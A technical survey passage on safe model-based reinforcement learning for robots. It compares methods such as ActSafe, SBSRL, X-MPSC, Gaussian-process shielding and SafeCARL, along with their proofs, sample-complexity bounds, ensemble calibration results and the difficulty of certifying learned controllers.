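| Route | Plausible return | Plausible safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9 to 11 | 5 to 8 |
| Nearby | 7 to 14 | 12 to 20 |
| Far corner | 6 to 18 | 10 to 40 |

An agent that is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety rules out any route whose highest plausible safety cost exceeds 25, then picks the remaining route with the highest plausible return. It therefore rejects the far corner and tries the nearby route. If that route earns only 7, the robot has lost a few points in one episode and gained data. A wrong guess about the safety of the far corner could put the robot in the hazard zone for 40 steps.

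New data narrow the ranges and may eventually show that the far corner is safe. But optimism about reward doesn't always lead the agent to collect such data. If the robot could learn about the corner only by driving along a stretch that earns at most 8, it would never take that stretch, because the familiar route earns at least 9. ActSafe therefore ignores the reward in its first phase. Among the policies it can show to be safe, it runs the one whose outcome is most uncertain under the model.

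### ActSafe: expanding a set of safe policies

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) models the next state as f\*(s, a) plus random noise, where f\* is unknown. The agent estimates f\* with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that, after n episodes, gives a prediction μ_n and a standard deviation σ_n for every state and action. σ_n is small near the data and grows farther away. The model is calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ, f\* always lies within β_n σ_n of μ_n, where β_n is a known multiplier.

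Let P_n(π) be the highest expected safety cost of policy π under any dynamics within these ranges. ActSafe adds a policy π to its safe set if the set already contains a policy π′ with

P_n(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

where D is an upper limit on the extra cost of running π instead of π′. The proof of safety needs four assumptions.

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| The agent starts with at least one safe policy | The first episode, before it has any data |
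| f\* is smooth, with a norm of at most B in the function space that belongs to the Gaussian process | Calibration, which ensures that P_n(π′) is at least the true cost of π′ |
| The dynamics and the safety cost are Lipschitz, so a small change of action has a proportionally small effect | The size of D |
| The noise is Gaussian, with the same known variance everywhere | The size of D |

The true cost of π is at most the true cost of π′ plus D, which is at most P_n(π′) + D and therefore at most d. The starting policies are safe by assumption, and if every policy in the set is safe before an update, every policy in it is safe afterwards, so the set only ever contains safe policies.

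The proof needs noise because noise makes the outcomes of two similar actions overlap. If the predicted next states differ by much less than the noise, the agent will often end up in the same places either way, so the expected future cost can't change much. With less noise, the outcomes overlap less and D grows.

D is very conservative. Suppose episodes last 200 steps, the safety cost is at most 1 per step, the Lipschitz constants are 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If π′ has a pessimistic cost of 20 and the budget is 25, the proof allows only policies whose actions are within about 0.00001 of those of π′.

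According to the second half of the theorem, after n\* episodes of exploration ActSafe finds a policy whose return is within ε of the best in the set it could reach by H rounds of expansion. The bound on n\* grows with T⁶/ε², where T is the length of an episode, so doubling T multiplies the bound by at least 64. With the figures above, two state variables, H = 1 and ε = 10, the bound exceeds ten trillion episodes. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on n\* and holds from the first episode.

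Because the first phase ignores reward, the theorem does not cover the return during exploration. Wendl and colleagues designed SOOPER partly to fix this. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to the ordinary reward, so the agent explores while it learns the task. They prove that the total return lost over N episodes grows more slowly than N, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

### ActSafe in practice: from Gaussian processes to images

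A computer can't list all the safe policies in a continuous problem, so the practical version of ActSafe accepts any policy whose worst-case cost under the current model is at most d. As and colleagues describe the accepted policies as a subset of the original safe set. That doesn't follow from the definitions, since a policy can pass the new test without being close to any earlier safe policy. Such a policy is still safe if the model is calibrated, because the worst case is then taken over a set of dynamics that includes the true ones.

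The first tests of ActSafe used Gaussian processes on a pendulum with a speed limit and a cart-pole with a limit on the cart's position. The planner estimated the worst case by simulating each action sequence several times and taking the highest cost. Over ten episodes of exploration, ActSafe incurred no safety cost on either task. A version that planned with the model's mean prediction did incur safety costs, as did OPAX, an exploration method with no safety limit. Both earned more reward than ActSafe after exploration, so pessimism reduced reward even on these small tasks.

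For tasks with camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of recurrent state-space models, which compress images into a compact internal state and predict how that state changes. This version departs from the theorem in several ways:

- Nobody has shown that the ensemble is calibrated.
- A penalty λσ on disagreement within the ensemble replaces the worst case, as in CAP, and the designer sets λ by hand.
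- The policy optimiser, LBSGD, adds a barrier term that becomes infinitely bad as the predicted cost approaches the limit. Its own guarantee requires unbiased estimates of the costs and gradients, which a learned model can't ensure.
- The agent first collects 200,000 steps of data with no safety requirement, because a network with random weights can't tell which policies are safe.

The last change removes the safe starting policy and therefore the guarantee for the first episodes. The 200,000 steps are 4% of the 5 million in each run.

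On three Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 25 and ten seeds, ActSafe exceeded the budget much less than CPO or either of two model-based agents, LAMBDA and a version of SafeDreamer. Its return was slightly below LAMBDA's. As and colleagues report these results only as curves, without numerical values. When they replaced LBSGD with an augmented Lagrangian method, the agent's return rose slightly but it no longer stayed within the budget throughout training, so safety during learning depends on the optimiser as well as on pessimism.

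ActSafe also tests a change in the dynamics, such as different floor damping, after 300,000 steps in a simulator. Without pessimism and LBSGD, the agent didn't always stay safe after the change. The paper includes no tests of ActSafe on a physical robot.

A safety limit can speed up exploration. On a cart-pole task that gives a reward only when the pole is upright and the cart is centred, ActSafe learned the task after a million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million and violated the limit. As and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller region that ActSafe has to explore. Jayant and Bhatnagar saw the opposite on Point Goal, where the constraint slowed model learning. One difference between the methods is that ActSafe seeks out uncertain states.

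### SBSRL: one constraint for each sampled world

ActSafe's worst case is a maximum over infinitely many possible dynamics, which its practical versions only approximate. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (SBSRL; Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces this infinite set with a finite one that a computer can check. Before learning starts, SBSRL draws M random functions from the Gaussian process, each a complete description of how the environment might behave. The agent may run a policy only if its expected safety cost is at most d − Δ_h under all M functions.

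The margin Δ_h allows for the fact that none of the samples will match reality exactly. If one of them is within h of f\* in every state variable, everywhere, a sufficient margin is

Δ_h = h √d_x T² C_max / σ_w

where d_x is the number of state variables, C_max the largest safety cost per step and σ_w the standard deviation of the noise. (Vignola and colleagues write ζ for h.)

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy that passes this test has a true expected safety cost of at most d, in every episode. The proof has four steps:

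1. The difference between f\* and a known prior guess, which may come from a simulator or old data, is smooth, with a norm of at most B. With enough samples, at least one is then within h of f\* with probability 1 − δ.
2. The same assumption makes the Gaussian process calibrated with probability 1 − δ. After each episode, SBSRL clips every sample to the calibrated range. Since f\* is inside that range, clipping can't move a sample further away from it.
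3. Because the noise is Gaussian, a policy's expected costs under f\* and under the close sample differ by at most Δ_h.
4. The true cost is therefore at most (d − Δ_h) + Δ_h = d.

The agent doesn't need to identify the close sample, because the policy has to pass in all of them. SBSRL also assumes that some policy has a cost of at most d − Δ under every function in the initial range, with Δ larger than Δ_h. This ensures that the agent always has a policy that passes.

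The number of samples must satisfy

M ≥ ln δ / ln( 1 − exp( −d_x (B²/2 + φ(h)) ) )

where exp(−φ(h)) is the probability that a random function from the Gaussian process, centred on zero, stays within h of zero everywhere. Suppose there are two state variables and the episodes, costs and noise are as in the ActSafe example. Keeping Δ_h below 5 then requires an h of less than 0.00001. With B = 1, δ = 0.05 and a prior standard deviation of 1, M has to be more than 160 billion. These samples cost computing time and no robot time, but the number is still out of reach. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large, and they used 30 samples.

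SBSRL also explores differently from ActSafe and SOOPER. It always maximises the predicted return, but requires each policy to collect a minimum amount of information, measured by the total uncertainty along its predicted path. If the policy with the highest predicted return already passes through enough uncertain states, the requirement has no effect. If no safe policy can meet the requirement, the model is accurate for all of them, so the agent stops exploring and runs the one with the highest predicted return.

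A second theorem proves that this happens after a finite number of episodes, which grows with 1/ε². It also assumes that the prior guess and the kernel (the function that sets how smooth the samples are) are Lipschitz, and that the information gained from new data levels off fast enough. The final return is within ε of the best return among policies that keep a margin below the limit and can be reached from a starting policy through a continuous series of such policies. This comparison excludes better policies that are separated from the starting policy by an unsafe region.

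### SBSRL's results in simulation and on a race car

With Gaussian processes, SBSRL came close to the best return on a pendulum and a cart-pole without violating the limit in any of five seeds. A version that applied the limit only to the mean prediction violated it on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL reached a good policy in fewer episodes than ActSafe, which spent its first three or five episodes only exploring.

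The main experiments didn't use the sampling method from the proof. They drew a new random prediction at every step, as PETS can, so the simulated environment didn't follow a single function. A comparison of three sampling methods suggests that the change in method made little difference.

| When SBSRL draws its samples | Does the proof apply, given enough samples? | Pendulum return | Cart-pole return | Violations |
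|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once, before learning | Yes | −190.3 | −274.8 | None |
| Again after each episode | Yes | −195.6 | −275.1 | Small, on the cart-pole |
| At every step | No | −185.5 | −274.8 | None |

The computing time of a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, so SBSRL needs a neural version for larger tasks. This version builds on MBPO and replaces the sampled functions with five networks. Unlike MBPO, SBSRL keeps the predictions of all five at every imagined step and trains its cost critic to give a separate estimate for each. The policy has to satisfy the limit in all five. Nothing guarantees that any of the networks is close to the true dynamics, and Vignola and colleagues say that the theorems don't apply to this version.

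The SBSRL experiments covered five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. Each run started with a model trained on recorded data, which could include unsafe behaviour. In 25 runs per task, SBSRL stayed within the safety limit throughout training and achieved higher returns than the baselines that were also safe. MBPO exceeded the limit on some tasks. On the cart-pole, five networks were enough, and larger ensembles stayed further below the limit but had slightly lower returns.

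The hardware test used SOOPER's race-car task. The safety cost was the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions, with a budget of 15. Because of delays in the controls and the motion-capture system, the model used a history of recent measurements, which gave it 45 inputs. SBSRL started with 25,000 real transitions from a safe but slow policy and then trained for 75 episodes. It improved on the starting policy and stayed within the budget, while a version that used only the average of the five cost estimates had higher costs. The published curves average three runs, so they don't show whether any single episode exceeded the budget.

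### How much more data strict safety needs

The bounds for ActSafe and SBSRL are upper limits, and a better proof might lower them. For small discrete problems, researchers know both how much data is enough and how much no algorithm can do without. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, consider an agent with S states, A actions and a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it asks about. The agent has to find a policy whose return is within ε of the best that the limit allows. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy's expected safety cost may exceed the limit by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the limit at all. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of samples needed is:

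| Requirement | Samples |
|---|---|
| Relaxed: violation of at most ε | SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) |
| Strict: no violation | SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²) |

The slack ζ, also called the Slater constant, is the difference between the limit and the expected cost of the safest possible policy. The relaxed figure is the same as for a problem with no safety limit, so a limit with a small tolerance costs no extra data. Strict safety multiplies the number of samples by

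1 / ((1 − γ)² ζ²)

With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 25, the factor is:

| Expected cost of the safest policy | Slack ζ | Extra data for strict safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 16 times |
| 15 | 10 | 100 times |
| 20 | 5 | 400 times |
| 24 | 1 | 10,000 times |

For a problem the size of CAP's gridworld, with 64 states and 4 actions, reaching an ε of 1 takes about 256 million samples in the relaxed case and about 100 billion in the strict case with a slack of 5.

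The slack ζ determines how much return the agent loses when it corrects a small error. If its policy exceeds the limit by e, the agent can get back to the limit by running the safest policy in a fraction e/ζ of its episodes. In the worst case, the safest policy earns nothing and the other earns the maximum return of 100, so the correction loses up to 100e/ζ in return. To keep that loss below 1 with a slack of 5, the agent has to estimate the safety cost to within 0.05. The relaxed case only needs an estimate to within about 1, and making the estimate 20 times more precise takes 400 times as much data.

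Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. On the hardest problems of this kind, no algorithm can avoid the factor.

A designer can avoid the need for extra data by giving up some return. An agent that solves the relaxed problem for a limit of 24 with ε = 1 finds a policy with a cost of at most 25, using only as much data as the relaxed problem requires. Its return is close to the best for a limit of 24 but may be well below the best for 25. With a slack of 5, lowering the limit by 1 can reduce the return by up to 20 of the 100 possible points, although many tasks would lose far less. The extra data is therefore needed to find a policy that is both strictly safe and nearly optimal.

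Later work found the same dependence on slack in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) covers tasks that never end, and its bound also contains the factor 1/ζ². For problems with several limits, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines the slack using the policy whose smallest margin across those limits is largest, so adding a limit can reduce the slack but never increase it. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) extends the comparison to larger problems whose dynamics are linear in a known set of features.

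A real robot has to reach a state before it can sample from it. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, show that this restriction needn't change the comparison. For episodes of H steps, their algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes in the relaxed case and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) in the strict case. The ratio is H²/ζ², which is again 400 for H = 100 and ζ = 5.

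In these results, strict safety applies to the policy that the agent returns at the end. Vaswani and colleagues' agent can query a simulator about dangerous actions without risk. Liu and colleagues' agent explores the real environment and is optimistic about both the reward and the safety cost. Unlike ActSafe, which assumes the worst, it subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from the predicted cost, so it tries policies that may turn out to be unsafe. Liu and colleagues limit the total violation during learning, but violations can still occur, and safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in the total.

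## Certifying a controller that relies on a learned model

A certificate is a proof, under stated assumptions, that a given controller stays safe in the real system. ActSafe and SBSRL have such proofs, but they don't cover the neural-network versions that control larger robots. Those versions rely on ensembles like the ones in PETS and MBPO.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the robot on the floor will never enter the hazard zone while PETS steers it. The proof has to establish four things:

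1. The model's prediction error stays below a known bound wherever the robot goes.
2. The ensemble's disagreement tracks that error closely enough to stand in for the bound.
3. If the robot has a safe plan now, it will also have one at the next step, and so on to the end of the episode.
4. PETS's random search always returns a safe plan when one exists.

An MBPO policy acts without a search, so a proof about it doesn't need the last of the four conditions. Standard PETS guarantees none of the four, and standard MBPO guarantees none of the three it needs. The same approach covers a safety budget, because Sauté RL's safety state makes running out of budget another failure to avoid.

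### How well disagreement measures error

An engineer can't use accuracy on the training data to bound the error elsewhere without also assuming that the dynamics are smooth. Even then, the bound grows quickly with distance from the data. If the true next position and the predicted one can each change by up to 1 cm for every centimetre the robot moves, then 10 cm from the nearest data point the error can be 20 cm larger than at that point. Gaussian processes turn a smoothness assumption into a calibrated range, as in ActSafe. Deep ensembles have no comparable theorem, so the evidence for them is experimental.

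An algorithm that only penalises uncertainty can work with an estimate that is higher where the error is higher, but a certificate also needs the estimate to be the right size. In a calibrated Gaussian model, for example, the true value lies within one standard deviation of the prediction 68% of the time. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested both properties on ten recorded 20-second walks of a four-legged robot, using a model with an ensemble of five networks that share most of their parameters. Disagreement between the networks ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over the first 100 predicted steps, but it was far too small.

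| Ensemble | Input to each new prediction | True values within one standard deviation, over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Five networks with shared layers, as released | The ensemble's average | 4.6% |
| The same five networks | Each network's own last prediction | 33% |
| Three separately trained networks | Each network's own last prediction | 48% |
| Five separately trained networks | Each network's own last prediction | 60% |

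The separately trained networks are the closest to PETS. The 60% figure comes from only four test trajectories, and the other figures come from 20.

The networks' disagreement understates their error even at the first step, before errors can compound. For the five separately trained networks, the mean squared error was 2.6 times what their disagreement implied, so the true standard deviation was about 1.6 times the stated one. A safety margin of 4.26 stated standard deviations, chosen for a risk of one in 100,000 per step, would equal only 2.65 true standard deviations, and the risk would be about one in 250. Over 1,000 steps, the expected number of breaches would rise from 0.01 to 4.

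Singh studied one robot and trained no policy. These figures measure the spread between the networks' average predictions but not the variance each network predicts. In this model, an unusual loss function pushes that variance towards zero. PETS trains on a different loss, so its predicted variance can make up some of the shortfall.

Engineers can try to correct the size of the uncertainty afterwards. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper, showed that recalibrating a dynamics model can improve an agent's performance. Singh multiplied the released ensemble's disagreement by a separate factor for each prediction length. The range meant to hold 68% of true values then did so, but the range meant to hold 95% held only 84% at 100 steps, because very large errors were more common than in a Gaussian distribution. A safety proof must account for those large errors. On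 walks the model had not trained on, the correction worked in only 72 of 180 tests.

Ensemble spread can also become less reliable for ranking model errors in the states that an optimiser seeks out. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) trained MBPO-style ensembles on recorded data. On recordings from other policies, the rank correlation between the ensemble's spread and its true error was 0.82 for the half-cheetah and 0.79 for the Hopper. They then trained policies inside the model and selected the ones whose returns it overestimated most. On these policies' rollouts, the correlation fell to 0.61 for the half-cheetah but stayed at 0.79 for the Hopper.

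Some results are more favourable. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) reports that its PETS-type ensemble was well calibrated, and Eisele and colleagues found their cart-pole model accurate wherever its ensemble was certain. In *Biased Dreams* (2026), Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues ran an ensemble on the half-cheetah's physical state variables from unfamiliar starting points. Its predictions became unstable, but its disagreement stayed high, so a planner would at least have been warned. In models that compress camera images, rollouts drifted back towards familiar states, and disagreement shrank while the error remained. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), which also studied image-based models, the correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 on data from a task policy but only 0.027 on data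 from random actions.

A PETS-type ensemble cannot directly detect a change in the dynamics. Its inputs are the current state and action, so if the floor becomes slippery, the same inputs still produce the same predictions and disagreement among its members. Disagreement can rise only once the robot slides into unfamiliar states. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested such a change on an image-based model of a pusher and a block. On a slippery floor, prediction error rose to 2.79 times its normal value, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal value. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%. A certificate based on an ensemble can therefore cover only the conditions under which the robot collected its data.

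### From a safe plan to a safe episode

A controller is recursively feasible if having a safe plan at one step guarantees that it will have one at the next. Short plans don't guarantee this. Suppose the car from the SMBPO example, which needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s, plans only one second ahead. With a wall 26 metres away, a plan to continue at 20 m/s looks safe because it covers only 20 metres, but a tenth of a second later no action can prevent a collision.

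The standard solution is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, a set of states in which a known backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the car, every plan would have to end with the car stationary, which takes a horizon of at least 2.5 seconds. At the next step, the car can drop the first action of its old plan, add "stay still" at the end, and have a safe plan again. The same argument applies at every later step, so one safe plan at the start is enough for the whole episode. With a safety budget, the plan also has to leave enough of the budget for whatever the backup controller will use, as SOOPER's check requires.

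PETS has no terminal set. It could plan far enough ahead to detect every irrecoverable state, but its model would then have to be accurate over the whole planning horizon.

Model error also invalidates the simple argument. If the real car is 10 cm ahead of its predicted position, the rest of the old plan may no longer be safe. The proof then has to cover a range of possible paths around the plan, and the width of that range depends on the error bound.

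### A policy defined by a random search

PETS chooses each action with a cross-entropy search rather than a formula that maps states to actions, so a proof would have to cover the search in every state the robot might reach. If one in 1,000 sampled action sequences is safe, a search with 2,500 samples finds no safe sequence 8% of the time, unless its later rounds move towards the safe ones. Convergence results for the cross-entropy method don't rule out such a miss when the search has only five rounds.

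The planner also has to check that a plan is safe. Showing with 99% confidence that a plan's risk of a violation is below one in 10,000 takes about 46,000 simulations without a violation, according to a formula in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026). (The paper gives this number for a risk of one in 100,000, which by the same formula would take about 460,000.) With its 20 particles, PETS can rule out only risks above about 21% at the same confidence, even if the model is perfect.

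A safety filter like Dyna-SAuR's, also called a shield, checks each action the search proposes and replaces any that fails with a backup. The proof then has to cover only the filter and its backup, not the search, because a poor search lowers return without making the controller unsafe.

### X-MPSC: a filter made from the ensemble

Ensemble model predictive safety certification (X-MPSC) places a safety filter between an MBPO policy and the robot. In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024), Gronauer, Haider and colleagues use the same five networks to train the policy and to check its actions at each step.

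1. The policy proposes an action.
2. For a candidate sequence of actions, each network predicts a path and a tube around it. The tube is a series of ellipsoids meant to contain the real state.
3. An optimiser looks for a sequence that keeps all five tubes within the safety limits and ends them in the terminal set. Among these sequences, it picks the one whose first action is closest to the proposal.
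4. The robot executes that action. If the optimiser finds no solution, the robot follows the rest of its previous plan.

The plan includes feedback that steers the robot back towards the predicted path, which stops the tube from growing without limit. Suppose each step adds an error of up to 1 cm and the feedback halves any existing deviation. The tube then extends 1 cm to each side after one step, 1.5 cm after two and never more than 2 cm. Without feedback, it would extend 25 cm after 25 steps.

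Gronauer and colleagues argue that the filter is recursively feasible under four assumptions: a safe backup controller exists; the robot starts in that controller's safe set and every plan ends there; disturbances are bounded and the dynamics are Lipschitz; and the ensemble is accurate enough to capture the real path. The last assumption is the error bound that a certificate is supposed to establish. They present the argument as an intuition supported by experiments, not as a full proof.

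The implementation weakens the argument in three places:

- **Width of the tubes.** As written, each new ellipsoid extends only one predicted standard deviation in each direction. If the predicted Gaussian were exactly right, the ellipsoid would contain the next state 39% of the time with two state variables and about 0.001% of the time with 12. A state outside the ellipsoid isn't necessarily unsafe, since the limits apply to at most two variables, but the tube doesn't contain all likely paths.
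- **The terminal set.** The algorithm estimates it from earlier states in which the optimiser found a solution, and includes every state between them. Nobody has shown that the backup controller works in all these states.
- **The optimiser.** It usually failed to find a solution in at most 2% of steps, but on a robot arm it failed in up to about 39%. After several failures in a row, the algorithm replaces the hard limits with penalties.

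The filter needs 8,000 transitions from a safe but low-performing controller, which is less than three minutes of data at 50 steps per second. In tests on a pendulum, a cart-pole, a two-joint arm and a drone, X-MPSC had far fewer violations during training than five model-free methods but did not eliminate them. Adding a physics model whose parameters were off by 20% reduced violations by roughly another factor of ten, to zero on the pendulum and nearly zero on the drone.

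Without the physics model, X-MPSC had a slightly lower return than Lagrangian TRPO, the model-free method with the highest return. The gap was small on the cart-pole and the drone and larger on the pendulum and the arm. Gronauer and colleagues show returns only as curves. The physics model also raised the return on several tasks, so better knowledge of the dynamics improved both safety and performance. Larger ensembles had fewer violations, but one inaccurate network can block a safe action because all five must predict that the action is safe.

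### Recovery-based shielding with Gaussian processes

Goodall and Belardinelli's shield replaces the ensemble with Gaussian processes and checks whether the robot could still recover after the proposed action. It predicts the outcome of taking that action and then following a backup controller for N steps. The robot may take the action if every predicted ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one lies in an invariant set, which the robot never leaves under the backup controller. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

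Every accepted action leaves a way back to the invariant set, so the shield is recursively feasible by design. The guarantee is a probability for the whole episode. If each check is wrong with probability at most 0.0001, the robot stays safe over 200 steps with a probability of at least 98%. The proof applies to any policy, including an untrained neural network.

The engineer must supply the backup controller and its invariant set in advance, and computing them requires knowledge of the dynamics. For the Hopper, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the controller from the simulator. The guarantee also requires calibrated Gaussian processes and predictions that stay close to Gaussian over many steps. In statistical tests on one obstacle task, the predictions departed from a Gaussian at 13 of 21 steps, although with 5,000 samples such tests detect even small departures.

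The proof also has a gap, because it limits the risk at each step of the recovery separately, while the robot has to stay safe at all of them. With a 100-step recovery, the risk for one check could be up to about 100 times the stated tolerance. Dividing the tolerance among the steps would fix this and only moderately enlarge the ellipsoids, from 3.7 to about 4.8 standard deviations.

At the end of training, the shielded agent had a measured safety probability of 1 on all ten tasks, averaged over five runs. Violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian processes had enough data to be calibrated. On seven tasks, the agent had the highest return among the methods that were always safe. It lost the most return on a cart-pole task with a target speed, where it scored 30.7, compared with 65.1 for a shield that uses the exact dynamics and 152 for CPO, which was safe 98% of the time.

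On the Hopper, the shield overrode the learned policy at every step, so the policy had no effect on the robot's behavior. The robot received the full bonus of 1,000 for not falling, but entirely through the backup controller's actions. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant overrides to the backup controller's limits and its small invariant set.

### SafeCARL: control-affine models and conformal prediction

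SafeCARL starts from approximate equations of motion and learns a correction to them. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the correction to a control-affine form, in which the next state is f(x) + g(x)u for a state x and an action u. f and g can be complicated, but doubling the action doubles its effect. In the paper's tests, this turns the filter's search into a convex problem, which standard solvers handle reliably. On a quadrotor, the search took 0.44 milliseconds, compared with 3.27 for a model without this structure.

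The filter uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and negative outside. A sampling planner similar to PETS proposes an action, and the filter finds the closest action for which

h(x′) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x) + S

where x′ is the predicted next state, γ is a constant between 0 and 1, and S is a margin for model error. With γ = 0.7 and no margin, h may fall from 1 to 0.3 in one step but can never fall below zero. With S = 0.05, it may fall only to 0.35.

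Close to the boundary, the margin can force the robot to turn back. If h = 0.02, the next value has to be at least 0.056. The theorem doesn't show that the motors can always achieve this, so recursive feasibility remains an assumption.

Conformal prediction sets S from past errors, without assuming anything about the model. If the 98th percentile of past errors is 0.05, then the next error will be at most about 0.05 with a probability of 98%, provided that past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A robot that moves into new areas while its model changes violates this condition. SafeCARL therefore uses an adaptive version, which updates the allowed miss rate α_k after every step:

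α_{k+1} = α_k + η (α − e_k)

Here α is the target miss rate, η is a step size, and e_k is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers α_k, which makes the next margin wider. Adding up the updates over K steps gives

average miss rate = α + (α_1 − α_{K+1}) / (ηK)

The last term shrinks as K grows, as long as α_k stays bounded, so the long-run average miss rate approaches the target even if the errors aren't exchangeable. With a target of 2%, however, the 20 misses allowed in 1,000 steps could all occur in a row when the robot enters an unfamiliar area. The adaptive rule therefore doesn't imply the 98% probability at each step that Zhou and colleagues claim.

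In 100 simulated runs on each system, SafeCARL kept the cart-pole safe in all 100 and the quadrotor safe in 98. Without the margin S, which allows for model error, those counts fell to 19 and 0, so the margin accounted for most of the safe runs. A run counted as unsafe if any step was unsafe, so the 98% doesn't test the claimed probability per step. The published reward curves leave out the safety filter, so they don't show how much the filter reduces return.

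| | X-MPSC | Gaussian-process shield | SafeCARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Data from a safe controller | Backup controller and invariant set | Approximate equations of motion and a barrier function |
| Guarantee | Informal argument that assumes an accurate ensemble | Probability for the whole episode, if the model is calibrated | Miss rate in the long run |
| Largest system | Drone, 12 state variables | Hopper, 11 | Quadrotor, 9 |
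| Return lost | Small on two tasks, larger on two | Up to 53% against a shield that knows the dynamics | Not reported |

All three methods rely on a controller or equations that an engineer already trusts. Learning then extends the range in which the robot can act, but it doesn't supply the original safe region.

### Testing a finished controller

An engineer can certify a finished controller by running it many times, and its origin matters little for this test. MBPO doesn't need its model after training, so the engineer tests the same kind of network that PPO produces. PETS can be tested the same way after freezing its model and search settings. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one episode in 100,000 goes over budget takes about 300,000 independent episodes without a violation. At 20 seconds per episode, that is 69 days of continuous driving.

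Such a test applies only to the tested conditions, and it can't prevent violations during training. Its result also stops applying when the controller changes. Retraining the model doesn't change a finished MBPO policy, but it does change how PETS acts, so PETS then needs a new test from the start.

### Is a model-based controller harder to certify?

The argument that learned models make controllers harder to certify by a proof in advance starts from the four conditions. A model-free policy has no model whose errors could mislead it while it acts, no ensemble to calibrate and no random search. The calibration experiments show that these extra conditions are real obstacles.

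Removing the learned model doesn't make safety easier to prove. A model-free policy network gives an action for every state but doesn't predict where the action leads. To prove that a robot stays out of a hazard zone, an engineer needs to know how the robot moves, either from physics or from data. If that knowledge comes from data, it is a learned model, and the engineer has to bound its error.

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues certify a controller with a Lyapunov function V, which works like height in a bowl whose lowest point is the target state. If V falls at every step from every state below the rim, the system can never leave the bowl, so the certificate has no time limit. Their method checks this condition on a grid of states. At each grid point, a Gaussian process gives a range for the next state, and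 the highest V in that range must be lower than the current V by a margin that allows for the gaps between grid points.

The check requires some prediction of the next state and a lot of computation. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points and one with 12 variables needs 10²⁴. Gronauer and colleagues cite the method as an example of formal guarantees that work mainly on systems with few variables.

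*RECREG* (2026), a second paper by Goodall and Belardinelli, provides the most direct comparison. It presents three versions of one shield for problems with a finite number of states. Each version estimates the probability of a future violation if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows a backup policy.

- With known dynamics, the shield meets its safety limit from the start of training.
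- With a learned model, it meets the limit with high probability after the agent has tried every action in every state a certain number of times.
- Without a model, the proof shows only that the shield becomes safe in the limit of unlimited experience.

The guarantee is therefore stronger with a learned model than without one, although someone might still prove a similar result for the model-free version. In either case, the guarantee requires more data than is feasible to collect. For 64 states, 4 actions, a 25-step horizon and a total risk of 5% over 100 steps, the bound for the learned model is more than a trillion visits to each state-action pair, ignoring constant factors. In experiments, both versions mostly reached the target with far less data. Goodall and Belardinelli also built a version for camera images, but its guarantee assumes that the learned model is accurate.

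On this evidence, the claim that model-based controllers are harder to certify is right about standard PETS, whose model and random search are both part of the controller. It is wrong about model-based learning in general, because proving safety in advance always requires a model. The comparison matters even less when a filter is used, because the proof for the Gaussian-process shield applies to any policy. An MBPO policy is therefore no harder to certify than a PPO policy behind the same shield.

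A model-based agent already has a model that a filter could use, but models that predict well tend to be larger than those a filter can check quickly. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion* describes a PETS-type network with four layers of 200 neurons. Gronauer and colleagues used at most 20 neurons per layer because larger networks made the filter's optimisation too slow.
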